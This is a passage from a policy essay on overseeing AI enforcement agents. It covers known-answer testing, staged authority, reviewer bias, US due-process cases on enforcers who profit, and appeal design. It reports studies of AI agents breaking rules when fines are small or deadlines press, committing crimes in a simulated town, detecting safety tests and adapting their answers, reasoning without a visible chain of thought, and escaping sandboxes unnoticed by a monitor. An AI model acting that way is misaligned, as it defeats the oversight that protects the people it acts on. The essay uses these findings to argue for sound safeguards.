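Telling an AI agent about a penalty that restrains a vendor can backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol gave 12 language models the role of a company's purchasing assistant. Each model had to choose a printer toner supplier under an environmental rule that required a certified one. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, compared with $2,800 for the cheapest uncertified one.

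When the prompt required a certified supplier but mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose one every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, the amount the company would save by breaking the rule. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the prompt described a large fine and a likely audit. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because the parents treated it as a price.

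Five of the 12 models still complied every time when the small fine was added. One of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, did so only when the prompt stated the rule as a command. When the prompt merely said that a regulation existed, adding the small fine cut its compliance from 60% to 8%. Each model faced each condition only 25 times, so the smaller drops among the other models may be due to chance.

The assistant had to obey a rule rather than enforce one, and it was told to watch costs, so an enforcement agent might react differently. Still, it would be prudent to put the $900 penalty in the vendor's contract and leave it out of the agent's prompt. Okamoto and colleagues give similar advice for models that react badly to stated fines.

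Deadlines were even more damaging. When the rule was softly worded and the fine small, an employee's plea of urgency reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less. An instruction to clear the backlog by Friday may deserve as much suspicion as a revenue target. The models' explanations mentioned the rule in 96% of the violations, so a reviewer who read them would have noticed most of the problems. But nobody had trained these models to satisfy such a reviewer, and that training could teach a model to leave the rule out of its explanations.

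Punishing the agent itself looks even less promising. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town in which ten agents, all running on a Grok model, could work, vote, steal, intimidate each other and burn down buildings. Agents could report crimes, and the offender lost points if the report was proven. In ten runs, an agent called Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time.

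This is weaker evidence against sanctions than it seems. Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. An act of intimidation also earned 80 points, while the expected penalty was at most about 69, because a proven report deducted 210 points but agents reported only about a third of crimes. Even an agent that calculated perfectly would have carried on. But the other nine agents committed only 11 crimes when a signed record made proof nearly certain, compared with 28 when proof depended on witnesses.

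Blocking the crimes worked much better. In eight other runs, software refused every criminal action, and no crimes occurred. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the blocking system, but the result is unsurprising because a refused action can't harm anyone. An agency's case system could similarly block a finding unless the file contains the employer's payslips and proof that the person received the letter. The system can confirm that the payslips are there, but somebody still has to check that the agent has read them correctly.

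## Testing the agent and keeping its decisions open to challenge

An agency can test how well an agent reads payslips before the agent has power over anybody, by giving it files whose answers the agency already knows and counting the mistakes.

### A test with known answers

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect old files and have independent reviewers establish the right answer to each, using evidence from outside the file where they can.
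2. Make sure that at least half concern innocent people, and that many of those people look guilty.
3. Run every file twice, once with the reward in the prompt and once without it.
4. Run both versions again after changing only the details that suggest whether the person could contest a finding, such as a lawyer's name or the fluency of a letter.
5. Compare the wrongful findings across the four versions.

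The most important files in the test are those of innocent people who look guilty, and they are also the easiest to leave out. One file might describe a student who worked for half the year, the kind of case that Robodebt's averaging got wrong. Others might involve a father and son with the same name at the same address, or a claimant whose employer overpaid her in May and took the money back in June. Successful appeals are a good source of such files, but they only cover people who managed to appeal, so the agency should also include mistakes it finds by rechecking uncontested cases.

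The version with the reward should use whatever incentive the vendor's real prompt mentions, such as a quota or the renewal of a contract. If the real prompt mentions none, adding a quota is still worthwhile to see what would happen if somebody wrote one in later. To test the effects of training as well, the agency should get the model as it was before the vendor trained it and run the same files on both models.

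Here are invented results for 300 innocent people.

| Wrongful findings in 300 innocent cases | File names a lawyer | File names no lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| No reward in the prompt | 6 | 6 |
| Reward in the prompt | 9 | 27 |

The reward added three wrongful findings among people with lawyers and 21 among people without. If no other outcomes changed and the reward had no effect, three changes would all go against the accused one time in eight, so the increase among people with lawyers could easily be luck. The chance of all 21 going against the accused would be about one in two million. This agent accuses people more readily when there is a reward, and mostly people who seem unable to fight back.

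If the agent had instead made 27 wrongful findings against people without lawyers whether or not the prompt mentioned a reward, deleting the reward would not help. The fault would lie in the model or the rules it was applying, and those would need to change.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so each version is worth running several times. But running 300 innocent people's files ten times each still tests the agent on only 300 people, and the test may miss errors on kinds of files that the sample doesn't include.

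### How many innocent cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no wrongful findings in 300 innocent cases. If its true rate of wrongful findings were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. For any test with no wrongful findings, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

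| Innocent cases, with no wrongful findings | True rate could still be | Wrongful findings if the agent then examines 100,000 innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A false-positive rate of 1% can be too high if few of the people the agent examines are guilty. If the agent examines 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 broke a rule, and catches 90% of those, it makes 1,800 correct findings. It also makes wrongful findings against 1% of the other 98,000, or 980 people, so more than a third of its findings are wrong.

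These calculations apply only to people like those in the test. A set of deliberately confusing files will exaggerate the error rate in ordinary work, and a set of ordinary files may contain no confusing ones. It is better to use both, with a random sample to estimate the error rate and a harder set to find weaknesses. The vendor should not see either set in advance, because it could train the agent on them. The agency should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model or the prompt.

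### Agents that notice the test

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as it does in a test. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Unrealistic data or inconsistent responses from software tools can reveal the test, and a model that notices may give the answers its evaluators expect. If an agent recognises all 300 cases as a test, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often it will accuse innocent people in real cases.

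Reading the agent's reasoning may offer only a partial solution. Many models write out their thinking before they act, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended monitoring it for signs of bad intent, but warned that the method was imperfect and might not last. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

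In December 2026 the institute reported that monitorability is declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked it in pre-release tests of new models and found that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

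According to the institute's figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes. Comparing a few payslips with a benefit claim probably takes less thought than the 40-minute problems, so an agent could decide such a case without leaving a record of its reasoning.

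The institute also told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. These tests measure what a recent model can hide when told to, so they do not estimate how often an enforcement agent would hide anything.

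An agency can make its evidence depend less on an agent's candour in two ways. One is to rely on comparisons like those in the first table, which count decisions and so work even if nobody can follow the agent's reasoning. The other is a *shadow run*, in which the agent processes the agency's real incoming files for a few months and nobody acts on its output. Staff decide the same files without seeing the agent's conclusions. Reviewers then investigate the cases where staff and the agent disagreed, and a random sample of those where they agreed. The files can't look artificial because they are real, but the agent might still notice that nobody replies to its letters. The agency should therefore keep inserting known cases into the live work after the agent starts.

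### Granting authority in stages

Even a good test leaves enough doubt that an agency would be unwise to grant an agent full authority at once. Utah has taken a gradual approach to AI in medicine, using agreements that temporarily relax state licensing rules. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the newest example, in which the company Nolla Health lets an AI system prescribe creams and other topical treatments for acne. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out similar stages for a system that renews existing prescriptions. The department also summarises the rules for a third company, Legion.

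| Company | Doctor approves each decision first | Doctor reviews each decision afterwards | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | 100 patients | 500 patients, reviewed daily | Weekly |
| Doctronic (renewals) | 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% each month |
| Legion (renewals) | 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, with over 99% agreement | Monthly |

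Legion's pass marks are the feature most worth copying. Doctronic's review plan lists the rates it will measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but doesn't set required levels for them. Karanicolas similarly criticised government AI policy for often using words such as "fair" and "safe" without a performance standard.

The pass marks are also less demanding than they look. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, Legion's system can have at most four disagreements, but with four, the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. That rate would not get Legion past its first stage, although choosing a new treatment involves more judgement than renewing an old one.

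A doctor's agreement doesn't prove that a recommendation is right, especially if the doctor had already seen it. The physicians overseeing the Nolla pilot also aren't fully independent, because they include the company's chief medical adviser.

Several of Utah's other terms would suit an enforcement agent. Doctronic must report its agreement rate with doctors separately for approvals and refusals, so a high rate on one can't hide a low rate on the other. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from changing its safety protocol without the state's written agreement and from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service.

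Enforcement calls for more caution than acne treatment because nobody chooses to be accused of fraud, whereas Nolla's patients choose to use the system and can go to a dermatologist if they don't like the result. An agency could tie the stages to the seriousness of the action as well as to the number of cases. The agent might begin by drafting requests for information, then issue small penalties that are easy to refund, and never stop a family's income without a person's approval. Each stage should also include enough findings against people to test how the agent makes accusations. If it clears 240 of its first 250 people, the agency has at most ten accusations to check.

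### When to stop

Officials found it very hard to stop the automated schemes of the 2010s. Robodebt continued for almost five years after the first written warning that it was unlawful. Karanicolas recommends planning for failure in advance so that agencies are willing to retire systems that don't work. The triggers need to be specific enough that nobody has to win an argument before acting on them:

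- Audits find more wrongful findings than a fixed limit allows.
- The agent alters a record, cites a document that doesn't exist, or makes a finding without the required evidence.
- Letters come back undelivered, or the share of people who never reply suddenly rises.
- Appeals arrive faster than staff can decide them.
- The vendor changes the model without a new test, or stops supplying logs.

A single forged record should be enough to stop the agent, because copies of the same agent may be doing the same thing elsewhere. The limit on errors, however, should allow for chance. Suppose auditors check 100 random findings every month, and the agency suspends the agent if four or more are wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would be suspended by chance about once every four or five years. An agent with a true rate of 5% would have a 74% chance of suspension each month, and would probably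 be suspended within two months.

An official whose budget doesn't depend on an enforcement agent's findings should also have the power to stop the agent. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the board wanted the Doctronic pilot halted. Under the draft agreement, the state's AI office or the company can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but the board only receives the results. Utah's agreements also run for only 12 months, so the pilots end unless someone decides to continue them.

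A suspension should also pause collection on recent findings of the same type, because stopping new findings does not help people who have already received one. The agency should tell those people why collection has been paused.

### People who check a machine's work

Staged authority depends on reviewers who are willing to disagree with the agent, and experiments suggest that people often aren't. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students using a computer aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without the aid noticed 97% of them. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

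Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

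Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, but the civil servants, who were tested soon after the childcare benefits scandal, showed no such pattern.

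The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at an American child-abuse hotline, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could form their own view. An employee who reads only the agent's summary of a taxpayer's letter doesn't have that independent information.

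Time also matters. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) found that people with more time were better at moving away from a wrong AI prediction. A reviewer clearing 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on the AI, such as having them decide before seeing its recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than showing an explanation did, but people disliked the ones that worked best. An agency that surveys its reviewers may therefore get complaints about the designs that most help them avoid following the AI's mistakes.

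The strongest evidence about independence and pay comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly chose some factories for a different system. Their auditors were assigned at random, earned a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

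The Gujarat trial changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much the change in pay alone mattered. The comparison is also imperfect because the trial's auditors were too lenient, while reviewers who share a vendor's fee would be too harsh. But in both cases, as with WISeR's clinicians, the reviewer's income depends on someone who wants a particular answer.

An agency can test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a recommendation it knows is wrong. If they approve most of these, their approval of the agent's other findings is weak evidence that those findings are correct. The agency may then do better to spend its review money on fewer, slower checks.

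### American law on enforcers who profit

For a century, American courts have been deciding when someone who enforces the law may gain from the result. They apply the constitutional guarantee of due process, or similar principles in state law, and are much stricter with judges than with prosecutors.

In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people accused of breaking the state's alcohol laws and received court costs only if he convicted them. He fined Ed Tumey $100 and earned $12 from the case. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge". It didn't require proof that the mayor had given in to it.

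The mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) earned nothing personally from convictions, but his court supplied more than a third of his village's income. The Supreme Court held that responsibility for the village's finances could tempt him just as much as personal gain. The village argued that Ward, the defendant, could have had a completely new trial in another court, but the justices held that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. The ruling matters for automated enforcement because agencies often defend a careless first decision by pointing to the right of appeal.

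*Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980) set a looser rule for prosecutors than for judges. A Labor Department office had fined a restaurant company for breaking child-labour rules and could keep such fines to cover its enforcement costs. The Supreme Court allowed this because the official who set the fine was acting like a prosecutor, and the company could get a fresh hearing before a judge with no stake in the outcome. The fines also came to less than 1% of the office's budget, and no official's salary depended on them. The justices acknowledged that some interests might be too large even for a prosecutor, but did not set a limit.

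California's courts have looked more closely at private lawyers whom governments hire. In *Clancy* (1985), a city hired a lawyer to close down an adult bookshop, at $60 an hour if he won and $30 if he lost. The state's Supreme Court disqualified him, because someone who uses the government's power to shut a business has to be neutral. In *Santa Clara* (2010), the same court let local governments use contingency-fee lawyers against makers of lead paint. That lawsuit didn't threaten to close a business or send anyone to prison. The court still required that government lawyers with no share in the fee control the case and decide on any settlement, and that the companies be able to contact them directly.

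*Harjo v. Albuquerque* (2018) set stricter limits on enforcers than *Marshall* had. Police seized Arlene Harjo's car after her son drove it drunk. The city's forfeiture programme paid its staff with money from seized cars and fees, and could spend whatever it raised. A federal judge ruled that this arrangement created a realistic risk of distorted judgement, and that the city had also violated due process by making owners prove their innocence. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came from a single trial court.

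### Which rule fits an agent that investigates and decides

None of these cases involved software. An AI agent has no income, so it can't be tempted the way the mayor in Tumey could. A court would probably ask who profits from the agent's decisions and how much control they have over it. A vendor that earns a fee for each finding and chooses the agent's prompt has a financial interest in more findings and could use the prompt to get them.

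It is not unlawful in itself for the same body to investigate a case and decide it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a medical board investigate a doctor and then judge the case. The problem arises when a body that does both is also paid for reaching a particular decision.

| What the agent does | Closest cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies leads that officials investigate | *Marshall* | A modest financial interest is probably acceptable |
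| Prepares a case that an official decides | *Santa Clara* | The official needs real control and no share in the fee |
| Issues findings that stand unless someone objects | *Marshall*, *Harjo* | Unsettled |
| Decides contested cases or appeals | *Tumey*, *Ward* | Neither the agent's operator nor its funder should gain from a finding |

The third row is the hard case, and it covers most of the systems that have done serious damage. A vendor could cite *Marshall*, where the fine also became final if the company didn't object within 15 days. But that company, Jerrico, was a restaurant chain with lawyers. In Michigan, only about 9% of wrongly accused people contested the finding, so the computer alone decided the other cases. No court is bound to agree, but the reasoning in *Ward* fits better than that in *Marshall* when most people never reach a neutral judge, because a hearing that hardly anyone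 attends can't do much to correct a biased first decision.

One Medicare case supports the stricter view. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed private insurers to appoint the officers who heard certain Medicare appeals. It relied on the government paying both the claims and the officers' salaries, which meant the insurers gained nothing by refusing claims. A vendor that earns a share of each refusal could not make that argument, although it could reply that other contractors hear its appeals. These constitutional limits bind only governments and those who act for them. Insurance law and the contract govern a private insurer whose agent refuses a customer's claim.

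European law restricts some automated decisions whether or not anyone profits from them, which is the first thing American courts ask about. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it is based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions, for instance where national law authorises the decision and protects people's interests. A company or agency could try to avoid the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends, but the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, about a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it refuses a loan. An agent that only recommends could count as the decision-maker on the same reasoning.

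### Appeals that people can use

A right of appeal protects people only if they can use it without a lawyer. The Supreme Court recognised this in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. The justices rejected a process that relied on written arguments because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case. They said recipients must be able to speak to the person deciding.

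For an enforcement agent, this means letting people object by telephone, by post, online or in person, free of charge and in their own language. The agency should wait to collect the money until the appeal is decided, since a person who has already lost it may not be able to afford to continue. It shouldn't treat silence as an admission until it has tried a second way of reaching the person. Whoever decides the appeal needs the power to cancel the finding and should receive no share of the money it raises.

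Some appeals can go ahead without the affected person doing anything. When a private Medicare Advantage plan reconsiders a refusal of coverage and upholds it, the plan must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. An agency could do the same with any finding that would take away someone's home or main income.

Making appeals easier also changes which cases are profitable. In the earlier example, the vendor has no costs, receives $100 per finding and pays a $900 penalty for each finding overturned. When a tenth of wrongly accused people contest, accusing everyone is profitable. If a simpler process raises that share to three tenths, the vendor loses money on accusations unless the chance of guilt is above 67%. Easier appeals have this effect only because the vendor pays the penalty on top of repaying the reward.

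People can't contest a finding they don't understand. A notice that says only "Our records show a discrepancy" gives a claimant nothing specific to answer. A useful notice might say that Hill Foods reported paying her $4,100 between March and June, that she declared $3,200 for the same months, and that the agency will treat the other $900 as undeclared income. She can then see that Hill Foods included her holiday pay from February. The notice should also attach the employer's report, cite the rule the agency applied, and say what evidence would change the result.

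An AI agent can write a notice like this for every case at almost no cost, but a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for the decision. The agency should therefore judge the finding by the evidence in the notice. If the employer's report doesn't support the finding, the agency should reject it, regardless of how the agent reached it.

A successful appeal should also help people who never appealed. If Hill Foods reported one worker's holiday pay in the wrong month, it probably made the same mistake with others, and the agent can search for them in minutes. This didn't happen under Australia's Robodebt scheme. Tribunal members hearing first-stage appeals repeatedly ruled against averaged debts. The tribunal didn't publish those decisions, and the department didn't appeal to the next stage, where the tribunal would have published its rulings. People who won their appeals escaped the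 debt, but the department kept sending the same demand to others.

Publishing the results would make this much harder to hide. For each type of case, an agency could publish how many findings it made, how many people contested them, how many failed and how long appeals took. It should add the error rate from its random rechecks, and break all these figures down by the groups that are easiest to pursue. A vendor or agency can still keep its reversal rate low by quietly dropping any case it expects to lose, so a finding it withdraws after a complaint should count as a reversal.
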